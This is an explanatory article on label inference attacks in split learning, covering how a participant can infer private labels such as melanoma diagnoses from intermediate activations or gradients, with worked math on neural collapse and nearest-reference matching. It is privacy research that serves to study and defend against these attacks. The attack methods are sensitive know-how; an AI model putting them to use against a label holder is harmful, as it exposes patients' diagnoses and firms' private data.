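# Inferring private labels from intermediate activations in split learning

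## What is split learning, and who sees the activations when labels are private?

Split learning lets several organisations train one neural network without pooling their raw data. They cut the network into two or three pieces, each organisation runs its piece on its own computers, and they exchange the numbers that come out at the cut. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) describes several versions for hospitals and clinics, which often can't share records because of privacy law and limited patient consent. In many such collaborations, one participant also owns the labels, the correct answers that the network learns to predict, and wants to keep them private. Another participant may try to work out the labels from the numbers at the cut, which researchers call a label inference attack.

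Suppose a screening clinic photographs skin lesions, and a hospital later learns from biopsies which of them were melanoma. The two want a network that predicts melanoma from a photograph, but the hospital may not simply hand over a list of who has cancer. *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) uses a similar example, in which anyone who learns that a patient's label is "cancer detected" knows the patient's condition without opening a medical record. Labels can also be commercially valuable. *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes a media platform that shows a company's advertisements. The platform knows what its users watch, but only the company knows which of them went on to buy. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of loan default records and mentions that WeBank, a Chinese bank, builds risk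 models of its corporate clients together with invoice agencies.

### One training step and one prediction

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable weights, and passes a new list of numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer outputs a prediction. The loss is a number that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight or activation, how much the loss would change if that number rose slightly. Training repeatedly computes the loss on a few samples and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

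In the melanoma network, the clinic runs the bottom model, $f$, which contains the layers from the photograph up to the cut. The hospital runs the remaining layers, the top model $g$. The two models meet at the cut layer, and the activations that cross it are called smashed data, or often embeddings or intermediate activations. Before training, the two sides run private set intersection, a cryptographic protocol that finds the patients they have in common, so each side knows which patient every row of numbers belongs to.

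For each training step, the clinic picks a batch of patients, computes $z = f(x)$ for each photograph $x$, and sends $z$ to the hospital. The hospital computes the prediction $p = g(z)$ and compares it with the diagnosis $y$ to get the loss $L$. It uses the loss to adjust the weights of $g$ and to compute $\partial L/\partial z$, the gradient with respect to the smashed data. It returns that gradient to the clinic, which carries the calculation back through $f$ and adjusts its own weights. The clinic and the hospital never exchange the photographs or diagnoses themselves. In an experiment on photographs of this kind, Li and colleagues split a network with six convolutional layers (layers that scan an image for local patterns) after the fourth, so $z$ consisted of 1,600 numbers for each photograph.

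After training, a prediction needs only the forward pass. The clinic sends $f(x)$ for a new patient, and the hospital computes $g(z)$. The hospital doesn't compute a loss or send back a gradient.

### Three ways to divide the network and the labels

| Arrangement | Who computes the smashed data | Who receives it | Who holds the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shared | Client | Server | Client and server |
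| Vertical setting | The party with the features | The label holder | The label holder, with the top model |
| U-shaped setting | Client at the first cut, server at the second | Server at the first cut, client at the second | Client |

In the simplest form of split learning, the client sends the server the labels, so the server doesn't need to infer them. For example, a hospital that owns both photographs and diagnoses runs the first few layers of the network, then sends the server the resulting activations, called smashed data, along with the diagnoses. The server uses both to compute the loss. It may still try to reconstruct the photographs, but that is a different attack.

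In the vertical setting, also called vertical federated learning, one party holds the features (the inputs) and another holds the labels, as the clinic and the hospital do. Here the clinic is the possible adversary. It produces the smashed data itself, from its own photographs and with its own weights, so it can look at every layer of the bottom model and run new photographs through it for as long as it likes. The hospital cannot blur or withhold these activations. It influences them only through the gradients it returns during training and any say it had in where to cut the network.

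More than one party may hold features. *Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the general form. Party $k$ computes $z^k = f_k(x^k)$ from its own share of the features, the label holder combines all the embeddings into one input for the top model, and each party gets back the gradient for its own embedding. An adversary among these parties has only part of the data on each patient.

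The names "aggVFL" and "splitVFL" cause confusion because researchers define them differently. Liu and colleagues use "aggVFL" when the label holder has no features of its own and "splitVFL" when it has some. In Jiang and colleagues' AggVFL, the label holder only adds up the parties' outputs and has no layers to train, while in their SplitVFL it trains a top model.

The U-shaped setting suits a hospital that has both photographs and diagnoses, lacks the computers for a large network, and does not trust the server with the labels. The hospital runs the first and last layers of the network, and the server runs the middle ones. The server passes the smashed data through its layers and returns the output, and the hospital finishes the prediction and computes the loss. Vepakomma and colleagues recommend this version for labels such as disease status. The client's part of the network can be small.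 *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare (2020)* describes a client that kept the first four layers and the final layer of a DenseNet, a common image classifier. For a U-Net, which outlines regions within an image, the client kept the first six layers and the last three.

Now the server is the adversary, and its position is nearly the reverse of the clinic's. It receives activations that someone else computed and can follow them through the middle layers to the output it returns, which may be one layer from the prediction. But it has no photographs and does not know the bottom model's weights. If it obtains a labelled photograph of a melanoma from elsewhere, it cannot compute the activations the hospital's bottom model would produce for it. It must first train a surrogate model that imitates the bottom model, or else know the diagnosis behind some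 of the activations it has received.

Either the client or the server can be the attacker, depending on the setup. In *Clustering Label Inference Attack against Practical Split Learning* (Liu and Lyu, 2022), the attacker is the client in the vertical setting and the server in the U-shaped one. *UnSplit* (Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek, 2022) also considers a setup in which the server stores the inputs and the client stores the labels.

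### What the adversary knows and what it wants

Most of these attacks assume an honest-but-curious adversary, which follows the protocol exactly but analyzes the data it sees, so the label holder notices nothing. Exceptions include *Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which also tests an adversary that tampers with how it updates its own bottom model.

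Authors differ much more over what the adversary knows besides the protocol's messages, and an accuracy figure means little until one knows which of these it had:

- The names of the classes, or at least their number. Jiang and colleagues argue that a party to the training needs to know the task anyway.
- How common each class is. Kariyappa and Qureshi, in *ExPLoit*, point out that the prevalence of a disease is often known and that average purchase rates for online advertising are public.
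- One reference example per class, meaning a sample whose label the adversary already knows. Liu and Lyu ask for no more than this.
- A small labelled set. Fu and colleagues use one for model completion, which trains a new top model on the finished bottom model. When Kariyappa and Qureshi reran that attack, they allowed it 4 labelled examples per class for images and 50 per class for advertising clicks.
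- A public dataset that resembles the private one. According to Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning*, the two need only have similar distributions.
- The architecture of the part it cannot see, that is, the number and type of its layers but not their weights. Erdoğan and colleagues rely on this.

Even a few labels can be hard to get. Kariyappa and Qureshi object that no human annotator could supply them for advertising, since a user's viewing record doesn't show whether they bought the product. The clinic could get labels more easily, because a dermatologist could judge some lesions by eye and a few patients might come back and mention their results.

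The adversary may want the labels of the training samples, which the label holder already has and used to train the network, or the labels of new samples, such as patients who come to the clinic next month. Liu and Lyu measured both with an attack that sorts the smashed data into groups and uses one reference example to label each group. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the attack recovered 81.4% of the training labels but only 26.0% of the labels of photographs the network had not seen. On CIFAR-10, which is easier and has ten categories, it recovered 99.7% and 72.3% respectively. Both results are for a cut close to the output, where conditions most favour the attack.

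For new samples, the adversary's accuracy should be compared with that of the complete network, because the adversary is predicting labels rather than recovering recorded ones. The complete networks correctly classified 50% of the unseen CIFAR-100 photographs and 79% of the CIFAR-10 ones, so on CIFAR-10 the adversary came close to matching the whole classifier on its own. This harms the label holder even if no training labels leak, since the adversary can now make predictions without it. Liu and colleagues also note that an adversary who wants to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that forces a chosen prediction, often has to infer training labels first.

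### Why gradients are a different source

Gradients leak labels more directly than activations do, because the label appears in the formula for them. Let $p$ be the predicted probability of melanoma, and let $y$ be 1 for a melanoma and 0 for a harmless lesion. Li and colleagues write the gradient that goes back across the cut as

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = (p - y)\,\nabla_z h(z),$$

where $h(z)$ is the score that the top model converts into the probability $p$. The factor $p - y$ is negative for every melanoma and positive for every harmless lesion. Since $\nabla_z h(z)$ pointed in broadly the same direction for all samples in their experiments, the sign of that factor splits the gradients into two opposed bundles. Their lengths differ as well, because networks tend to be less sure of positive cases, which makes $p - y$ larger in size for them. Smashed data contains no such term. It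 depends on the photograph and the weights of $f$, so the label can show up in it only as far as the photograph reveals the label or earlier training steps have pressed it into those weights. But a gradient exists only while somebody computes a loss from a known label. When the clinic sends a new patient's activations after training, the hospital has no diagnosis to compare with and returns no gradient. Gradients also shrink towards zero as training converges.

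Gradients reveal more about the labels than activations do, while they are available. Erdoğan and colleagues try each possible label in turn, compute the gradient that a randomly initialised copy of the label holder's layer would return, and pick the label whose gradient is closest to the real one. This recovers every label, but only if the label holder keeps a single layer and the adversary knows its architecture. With several layers on the label holder's side, Kariyappa and Qureshi found that the same attack was 11% accurate on CIFAR-10, about the same as guessing. Their own method trains a surrogate top model and a set of guessed labels together until they reproduce the gradients that the adversary received. It reached 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 94.4% on CIFAR-100, compared with 61.3% and 15.3% for model completion. This comparison somewhat understates how much activations can reveal, because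 the networks had trained for only ten passes over the data, and attacks that use activations improve as the bottom model does.

### How to tell whether an attack worked

Accuracy is the share of labels that the adversary gets right. It should be compared with the chance level, which is the accuracy of guessing without the activations. The chance level is 10% with ten equally common classes and 1% with a hundred. An attack with 22% accuracy on CIFAR-100 therefore gets most labels wrong but is still 22 times as accurate as chance.

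Accuracy can be misleading when one class is much more common than the other. Suppose the clinic has photographed 1,000 lesions and 30 of them are melanomas. An adversary who labels every patient negative is right 97% of the time but has learned nothing about anyone. Another adversary flags 74 patients, 24 of whom have melanoma. With 6 missed cases and 50 false alarms, its accuracy is lower, at 94.4%, even though it has identified 80% of the patients with melanoma. Such imbalances are common. Fewer than 2% of the images in the public skin-lesion collection that Li and colleagues used are positive, and about 90% of the clicks in Criteo, an advertising dataset often used in these experiments, led to no purchase.

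For two-class problems like this, researchers therefore often report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The adversary gives each sample a score, higher for samples it thinks are positive. The curve plots the share of positives scoring above a threshold against the share of negatives scoring above it, as the threshold is lowered. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen negative, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means the scores rank positives above negatives no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the classes completely. The adversary who always answers "negative" gives every sample the same score and gets 0.5, while the one who flagged 74 patients gets about 0.87.

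Li and colleagues call this quantity the "leak AUC" when the scores come from an attack. Researchers can compute it without choosing a threshold, but a real adversary has to choose one and cannot check the choice without labels. Kariyappa and Qureshi report clustering accuracy, which similarly leaves out part of the adversary's task. It measures how well the attack groups samples of the same class, as if the adversary also knew which group was which. To turn the groups into diagnoses, the adversary would need a reference example from each class, or classes so unequal in size that the small group can only be the melanomas.

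## Why do activations of samples with the same label end up close together?

The clinic never receives a diagnosis, but every gradient it gets from the hospital depends on one. Over many training steps, these gradients adjust the bottom model's weights until photographs with the same diagnosis produce similar activations. The clinic keeps these weights after training, so its bottom model still groups new photographs by diagnosis.

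### How a label moves an activation

The algebra is simplest when the hospital keeps only the last layer. That layer has a weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$ and computes a score for the class, $s_c = w_c \cdot z + b_c$, where $b_c$ is a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, $p_c = e^{s_c}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, is $L = -\log p_k$, where $k$ is the true class. Substituting the formula for $p_k$ and differentiating gives

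$$L = -s_k + \log \sum_j e^{s_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c} = p_c - y_c,$$

where $y$ is the one-hot label, a list with a 1 for the true class and a 0 for every other class. Each score changes with $z$ at the rate $w_c$, so by the chain rule the hospital returns the gradient

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, w_c = (p - y)W,$$

where $W$ is the matrix whose rows are the weight vectors. Liu and Lyu derive this formula and extend it to earlier layers, where the derivative of the scores with respect to that layer's activations takes the place of $W$.

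Suppose there are three classes, the true class is 1, and the network predicts $(0.2, 0.5, 0.3)$. Then $p - y = (-0.8, 0.5, 0.3)$. Training moves against the gradient, so the step adds a multiple of $0.8w_1 - 0.5w_2 - 0.3w_3$ to the activation. This moves the activation towards class 1's weight vector and away from the other two, especially class 2's, because class 2 had the highest predicted probability.

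Let the activations be two-dimensional, with $w_1 = (2, 0)$, $w_2 = (-1, 1)$, $w_3 = (-1, -1)$ and all constants zero. The activation $(-0.22, 0.26)$ then produces the prediction above. A step of size 0.1 moves it to $(0.02, 0.24)$, and the probability of class 1 rises from 0.20 to 0.34. If a sample of class 2 had produced the same activation, $p - y$ would be $(0.2, -0.5, 0.3)$ and the step would move it to $(-0.28, 0.34)$. The two samples start at the same point and move apart only because their labels differ.

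The hospital's weight vectors also move. The gradient for $w_c$ is $(p_c - y_c)z$, so the same training step moves $w_1$ and the activation towards each other. This slows as predictions improve but never stops, because the probability of the true class never reaches 1. At a probability of 0.99, the factor for the true class is $-0.01$ instead of $-0.8$.

The clinic cannot set $z$ directly, however. It can only adjust the weights of $f$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix of derivatives of $f(x)$ with respect to those weights, and let $q$ be the returned gradient, written as a column. A small step of size $\eta$ on photograph $x$ changes the activation of any photograph $x'$ by about

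$$\Delta f(x') \approx -\eta\, J(x')\,J(x)^{\top} q.$$

For the photograph used in the step, $x' = x$, and the product $J(x)J(x)^{\top}$ can stretch or tilt the intended movement but cannot reverse it. Another melanoma with a similar border and colour will have a similar $J$, so its activation moves in much the same direction even though the step did not use that photograph. The activation of a similar-looking harmless lesion also moves that way, until the lesion's own training steps push it back. Over many steps these opposing pushes largely cancel, except on features that differ between melanomas and harmless lesions, so the bottom model learns to separate the two even though the clinic never had the labels.

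The grouping is looser when the hospital keeps several layers. The derivative of the scores with respect to $z$ then varies between photographs, so two melanomas with identical predictions can receive gradients in different directions. The loss depends directly only on the final scores, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) describes any separation of the classes in intermediate layers as a by-product.

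### Measuring how tightly the classes group

Within-class variance is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean of its class. Between-class variance is the average squared distance between a class mean and the overall mean, when all classes are equally common. The first divided by the second is small when the groups are tight and far apart, and it doesn't change if all the activations double in size. Here is the calculation for eight invented activations at two points in training:

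| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Melanomas | (3, 0), (−1, 0), (1, 2), (1, −2) | (4, 0), (2, 0), (3, 1), (3, −1) |
| Harmless lesions | (1, 0), (−3, 0), (−1, 2), (−1, −2) | (−2, 0), (−4, 0), (−3, 1), (−3, −1) |
| Class means | (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | (3, 0) and (−3, 0) |
| Within-class variance | 4 | 1 |
| Between-class variance | 1 | 9 |
| Ratio | 4 | 0.11 |

Early on, one melanoma lies exactly on the mean of the harmless lesions. Later, lesions of the same class are at most 2 apart and lesions of different classes are at least 4 apart. One labelled melanoma would then be enough to find the other three.

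*A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (Gawade, Fischer et al., 2026) uses this simple ratio. Many other papers use $\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})/C$, where $\Sigma_W$ and $\Sigma_B$ are the within-class and between-class covariance matrices, $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse (a substitute for the inverse when a matrix has none), and $C$ is the number of classes. This version counts variation only in directions in which the class means differ, and its values are not comparable with those of the simple ratio. In the early column it equals 1. If a layer halved every vertical coordinate, this version would stay at 1, while the simple ratio would fall from 4 to 2.5. An adversary who compares activations by ordinary distance would benefit from that change, so the simple ratio better indicates the adversary's chances of inferring labels.

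### Neural collapse in the last layer

The best-known evidence comes from Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They trained 480 networks of three types on seven image datasets and recorded the activations that enter the last layer. They kept training long after the networks classified practically every training image correctly. The activations moved towards a simple arrangement that they named neural collapse:

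- Within-class variation shrinks towards zero, so all training samples of a class end up at nearly the same point.
- The class means end up equally far from the overall mean and as widely spread as possible. Seen from the overall mean, two class means are in opposite directions, and three are 120 degrees apart.
- The weight vector of each class lines up with the mean of that class.
- The network's decision becomes the same as choosing the class with the nearest mean.

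Papyan and colleagues proved that once the samples' activations sit on equally spread class means, an optimal last layer must have weights aligned with those means and assign each sample to the class with the nearest mean. They observed, but did not prove, that the activations collapse onto the means in the first place. The gradient formula doesn't fully explain this collapse either, since the gradient moves an activation only along the class weight vectors and leaves other differences between two melanoma samples unchanged.

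An adversary who could see fully collapsed activations could label every training sample using one reference example per class. But Papyan and colleagues measured the collapse on training images, in datasets with equally many images per class, whereas the clinic has 30 melanomas among 1,000 lesions. New samples also collapse less. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that for a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, the collapse did not appear on test images. In some settings, more collapse on the training data even went with worse test performance. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves an upper bound on the gap between the within-class variance of the training samples and that of the population they come from. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$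 training samples per class, so halving it takes four times as many samples. The two results are compatible because the bound still allows a large gap when a class is small.

Exact collapse is an idealisation even on training data. According to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022), the deepest activations usually vary less within a class than intermediate ones but do not converge to a single point. *MahaVar* (2026) notes that complete collapse requires training long past zero error, though the trend appears earlier across many architectures. In the late column of the table, the classes are far from complete collapse but already easy to tell apart.

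### What happens in earlier layers

The cut often lies well before the last layer, so the clinic's activations need not look like this. He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, measured separation at every layer of trained networks, using the covariance formula without the division by $C$. They found that each layer multiplied the value by roughly the same factor:

$$D_l \approx \rho^{\,l} D_0,$$

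where $D_0$ is the value for the raw images and $D_l$ the value after $l$ layers. In a 20-layer network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, $\rho$ was 0.818, so the value halved about every three and a half layers. By this formula, 37% of the original value remains after five layers, 13% after ten and 5% after fifteen.

This regularity takes time to develop. In an untrained network, $D$ can rise from layer to layer. During training, the early layers improve first and the later ones catch up. In one 20-layer network, the regularity began to show after about 100 passes over the data, before neural collapse appeared.

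He and Su did not find the law in the language model BERT or in networks without batch normalisation, which rescales activations using the statistics of each batch. They also compared two networks with about the same training loss and accuracy, and only one spread the separation evenly over its layers. A label holder therefore cannot tell from accuracy alone how much of the separation happens in the bottom model. *Spring-block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) relates how separation is divided between shallow and deep layers to the strength of the network's nonlinearity and to noise from sources such as the data, the learning rate and the batch size.

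Other measurements also show that separation increases with depth, but they differ on where most of the increase occurs. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, studied three architectures on five image datasets. Within-class variability fell mainly in the earlier layers and then levelled off, while the class means kept spreading apart through the whole network. The exception was CIFAR-100, where within-class variability did not fall significantly during training.

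That exception may not be a general property of datasets with many classes. In *Topological Neural Collapse*, Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto (2026) trained six-layer networks with a very similar recipe and averaged the results over ten runs. Once training had begun, the ratio was lower in deeper layers, and it kept falling at every layer as training continued. In the last hidden layer, it fell from 21.3 to 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and from 48.1 to 0.0013 on CIFAR-100. Both teams used squared error instead of cross-entropy, but its gradient has the same form, except that raw scores replace probabilities and there is an extra factor of 2.

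Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto also found that many units in the last hidden layer output zero for every training sample of some classes but not of others, a pattern these variance ratios do not describe. On CIFAR-10, about half of the 4,096 units did this. The positions of the zeros alone can therefore help identify a sample's class.

Mathematical explanations exist mainly for linear networks, whose layers only multiply by weights and add constants. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) proves that the ratio of within-class to between-class variation shrinks geometrically from layer to layer in such networks. The proof requires nearly orthogonal inputs and particular conditions on the trained weights. Gawade and colleagues derived a similar law in which the ratio falls by a factor of roughly $e^{-rL/N}$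 over $L$ layers of width $N$, where $r$ depends on the data and the network. In their theory, a wider network therefore separates the classes more slowly from layer to layer. The theory assumes that all classes, and all samples within a class, are interchangeable, which is not true of real photographs.

Linear theory probably describes the later layers of a real network better than the early ones. When Wang and colleagues replaced the last five layers of an eight-layer network with linear ones, the linear layers compressed the classes much as the nonlinear layers had. But *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks* (2025) argues that the theory cannot explain how the early layers make the classes linearly separable, because it assumes they already are in the input. In *Flat oceans* (2026), networks with three kinds of nonlinearity all developed concentrated activations, to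 differing degrees, while a control without nonlinearity showed no comparable effect.

### Classes can be separable before they form clusters

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations of one layer, using the true labels, without changing the network. Alain and Bengio attached probes to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. On new images, a probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 88% after three of the network's 16 blocks, 76% after seven, 51% after thirteen and 31% after the last. Later layers can arrange the information about a photograph so that a simple classifier can use it, although they cannot add to that information.

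Some of this clustering occurs without training. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, untrained layers with random weights reduced the probe error from 8% to 2%. Researchers still disagree about how much label information training adds to a bottom model and how much was already easy to extract from the data.

A good probe result shows that a boundary between the classes exists, but not that each class forms a compact group. Two long, thin clouds of points lying side by side are easy to separate with a line, yet a point at the end of one cloud may be closer to the other cloud than to most of its own. Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found that large networks handle the two tasks in different layers. The early layers make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, barely improve the probe but pull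 each class towards its centre and move the centres apart. They recorded the first layer at which a probe reached 95% of the network's final accuracy:

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CINIC-10 (ten classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| ResNet-34 | 20 | 29 | 17 |

An adversary with many labelled examples could train something like a probe and should gain little from a cut deeper than these layers, but one with a single reference example per class relies on distances, so it should continue to benefit as the tunnel brings activations of the same class closer together. Masarczyk and colleagues also found that tasks with fewer classes tended to have longer tunnels. In a two-class task such as melanoma, the classes may therefore be almost fully separated quite early in the network.

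### What the geometry predicts about leakage

In the vertical setting, labels should become easier to infer as the cut moves towards the output, because the clinic then runs more of the layers that separate samples by label. The hospital can make the labels harder to infer by keeping more layers, but only if the layers before the new cut don't already separate the samples.

In the U-shaped setting, the second cut matters more for label privacy than the first. Keeping more early layers on the client's side doesn't protect the labels, because the server still has the output of its own last layer. If the client keeps only the final layer after the second cut, as in the DenseNet experiment described earlier, the server computes the activations in which neural collapse occurs.

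Leakage should also increase with training time, even after the network stops making mistakes on the training data. Language models may follow this pattern even though BERT departs from the law of data separation. In *Label Privacy in Split Learning for Large Models with Parameter-Efficient Training* (2024), a language model's activations were not clearly grouped by label at the start of fine-tuning but gradually separated into clusters.

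A poor model should leak less, so Liu and Lyu advise against attacking smashed data while the network is far from convergence. Neural collapse also suggests a limit on the attack's accuracy for new patients. If the network in effect chooses the nearest class mean, an adversary who applies the same rule to the same activations will reproduce the network's predictions, including its errors. The adversary should then be about as accurate as the network. This limit doesn't apply to training samples, because a network can fit almost every training label and still misclassify many new photographs.

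## How well does matching to the nearest labelled example work?

An adversary who knew the class means could copy the network's own rule and choose the nearest one. Usually it has only a few reference examples, so the simplest attack uses those instead of the means. It gives each activation the label of the closest reference example. With one labelled melanoma and one labelled harmless lesion, the clinic computes two distances for each patient and picks the label with the smaller one. For an activation $z$ and reference activations $r_1, r_2, \dots$ with known labels $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the rule is

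$$\hat{y} = y_j, \qquad j = \arg\min_i \lVert z - r_i \rVert^2 .$$

Shabbir and colleagues credit this rule to *Similarity-Based Label Inference Attack Against Training and Inference of Split Learning* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2024). They describe it as an attack for use after training, when gradients are no longer available. The adversary doesn't need to train its own model.

The references and the activations must come from the same version of the bottom model. The clinic can run its labelled photographs through the model again whenever the weights change. A server in the U-shaped setting can't do this, and an activation it stored early in training may no longer lie near newer activations of the same class.

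### Distance or angle

Some attacks compare activations by the angle between them instead of the distance. The cosine of the angle is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Liu and Lyu note that for vectors of length 1 the two measures are interchangeable, because

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 + \lVert y \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot y = 2 - 2\cos(x, y).$$

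The nearest reference is then also the one with the highest cosine. For vectors of other lengths the two measures can disagree. Suppose the melanoma reference is $(4, 2)$, the harmless reference is $(1, 2)$, and a new patient's activation is $(2, 1)$:

| | Melanoma reference | Harmless reference | Label chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 5 | 2 | Harmless |
| Cosine | 1 | 0.8 | Melanoma |
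| Squared distance after scaling to length 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Melanoma |

Whether to normalise activations (scale every vector to length 1) depends on why they differ in length. In some networks, doubling the brightness of a photograph doubles every activation. The new patient's photograph may then be a darker picture of a similar melanoma, in which case normalising removes an irrelevant difference. But if melanomas produce longer activations than harmless lesions, normalising removes evidence about the label. For example, it would move references at $(1, 1)$ and $(4, 4)$ to the same point. Normalising also magnifies activations close to zero, whose direction may be mostly noise.

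The case for normalising is stronger for gradients, since two samples of the same class can have gradients of very different lengths if the network predicts one more confidently than the other. Liu and Lyu therefore use cosine similarity for gradients and Euclidean distance for smashed data. Their pseudocode normalises every input, but in the text they specify normalising only for gradients.

### Why a single reference can mislead

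The eight invented activations from the previous section show how much the rule's accuracy can depend on which labelled examples the adversary has. Late in training, any one melanoma and any one harmless lesion are enough to label the other six correctly. Early in training, the melanoma at $(3, 0)$ and the harmless lesion at $(-3, 0)$ give four correct labels out of six, while the melanoma at $(-1, 0)$ and the harmless lesion at $(1, 0)$ give none. Matching the same early activations to the true class means would label six of the eight correctly.

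Activations have many more than two dimensions, and that makes the problem worse. Take two classes whose means, $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, are a distance $D$ apart. Each activation equals its class mean plus independent Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The adversary has one reference per class, $a = \mu_A + u$ and $b = \mu_B + v$, and wants to label a new sample $x = \mu_A + e$, where $u$, $v$ and $e$ are the noise. Writing $\Delta = \mu_A - \mu_B$, the difference between the two squared distances is

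$$T = \lVert x - b \rVert^2 - \lVert x - a \rVert^2 = D^2 + 2\Delta \cdot e - 2\Delta \cdot v + \left(\lVert v \rVert^2 - \lVert u \rVert^2\right) + 2e \cdot (u - v).$$

The adversary makes a mistake when $T$ is negative. Every term after $D^2$ averages zero, so the mean of $T$ is $D^2$. The variances follow from three facts: $\Delta \cdot e$ has variance $D^2 s^2$, the squared length of a noise vector has variance $2ds^4$, and the product of two independent noise vectors has variance $ds^4$. The terms are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. With $s = 1$, $D = 6$ and $d = 128$ they are:

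| Term | Source of the variation | Variance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2\Delta \cdot e$ | The new sample, along the line between the means | $4D^2s^2$ | 144 |
| $-2\Delta \cdot v$ | The other class's reference, along the same line | $4D^2s^2$ | 144 |
| $\lVert v \rVert^2 - \lVert u \rVert^2$ | One reference lying further from its mean than the other | $4ds^4$ | 512 |
| $2e \cdot (u - v)$ | Chance resemblance between the sample's noise and the references' noise | $8ds^4$ | 1,024 |
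| Total | | $8D^2s^2 + 12ds^4$ | 1,824 |

$T$ is the sum of many small independent contributions, so it is approximately normally distributed. Its mean is 36 and its standard deviation is $\sqrt{1824} \approx 42.7$. Zero is therefore 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, and $T$ falls below zero about 20% of the time.

If the adversary knew both means exactly, $u$ and $v$ would be zero and the variance would be 144. The standard deviation would then be 12, so zero would lie three standard deviations below the mean and the error would be about 0.13%. Noise in the two references therefore raises the error by a factor of about 150, even though the distance between the classes is unchanged.

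This happens because a typical reference lies $\sqrt{128} \approx 11.3$ from its own class mean, almost twice the distance between the two means. The new sample is typically about 16.0 from the reference of its own class and 17.1 from the other, a difference small enough for chance to reverse easily. With exact means, the sample's noise in directions unrelated to the label adds the same amount to both squared distances, so it cancels when they are compared.

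### More references, more dimensions and more classes

Averaging several labelled examples of each class gives a better estimate of the means. If the adversary averages $m$ of them, the variance of the reference noise drops to $s^2/m$ and the total becomes $4D^2s^2(1 + 1/m) + 8ds^4/m + 4ds^4/m^2$:

| Labelled examples averaged per class | Variance of $T$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,824 | 20% |
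| 2 | 856 | 11% |
| 5 | 398 | 3.6% |
| 20 | 204 | 0.6% |
| Exact means | 144 | 0.13% |

An adversary who has five references per class and copies the label of the single nearest one, instead of averaging each class's references first, would still be wrong about 13% of the time, because each distance includes the noise of an individual reference.

Training samples should also make better references than new ones, because training pulls their activations closer to their class means. If the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation of 0.3 for references and still 1 for new patients, one reference per class gives an error of about 1.2%. This assumes that new samples scatter around the same means as the training samples, which is only roughly true.

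Extra dimensions that carry no label information can make matching much less accurate. Li and colleagues' skin-lesion network sent 1,600 numbers per photograph. With that many dimensions and the same $D$ and $s$, one reference per class would give a 40% error rate, close to the 50% expected from guessing, while the error with exact means would stay at 0.13%. An adversary might therefore do better after discarding some directions. Liu and Lyu tried principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, before running their clustering attack on smashed data. With a suitable number of dimensions, it improved accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), Fashion-MNIST and images of tissue that may contain cancer. They attribute this to the sparsity of smashed data, from which the method can extract the dominant elements. It could also reduce accuracy if the classes differed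 mainly in a direction with little overall variation.

The noise in real activations is not independent across dimensions either. If both classes have the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the term $12ds^4$ becomes $12\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma^2)$, which is larger when the same total noise is concentrated in fewer directions. Concentrating the noise of the 128-dimensional example in 32 directions quadruples the term and raises the error from 20% to about a third, even though the classes are just as far apart.

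Matching becomes less accurate as the number of classes grows, because the correct reference must be closer to the sample than every other reference. With ten equally common classes whose means are all 6 apart in 128 dimensions, an adversary with one reference per class would label only about 38% of samples correctly. Guessing would get 10% right, and matching to the exact class means would get at least 98% right.

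### Rare diagnoses

With 30 melanomas among the clinic's 1,000 lesions, an adversary with a 20% error rate in each class finds 24 melanomas and raises 194 false alarms. The rule does not account for how rare melanoma is, so only 11% of the lesions it flags are melanomas.

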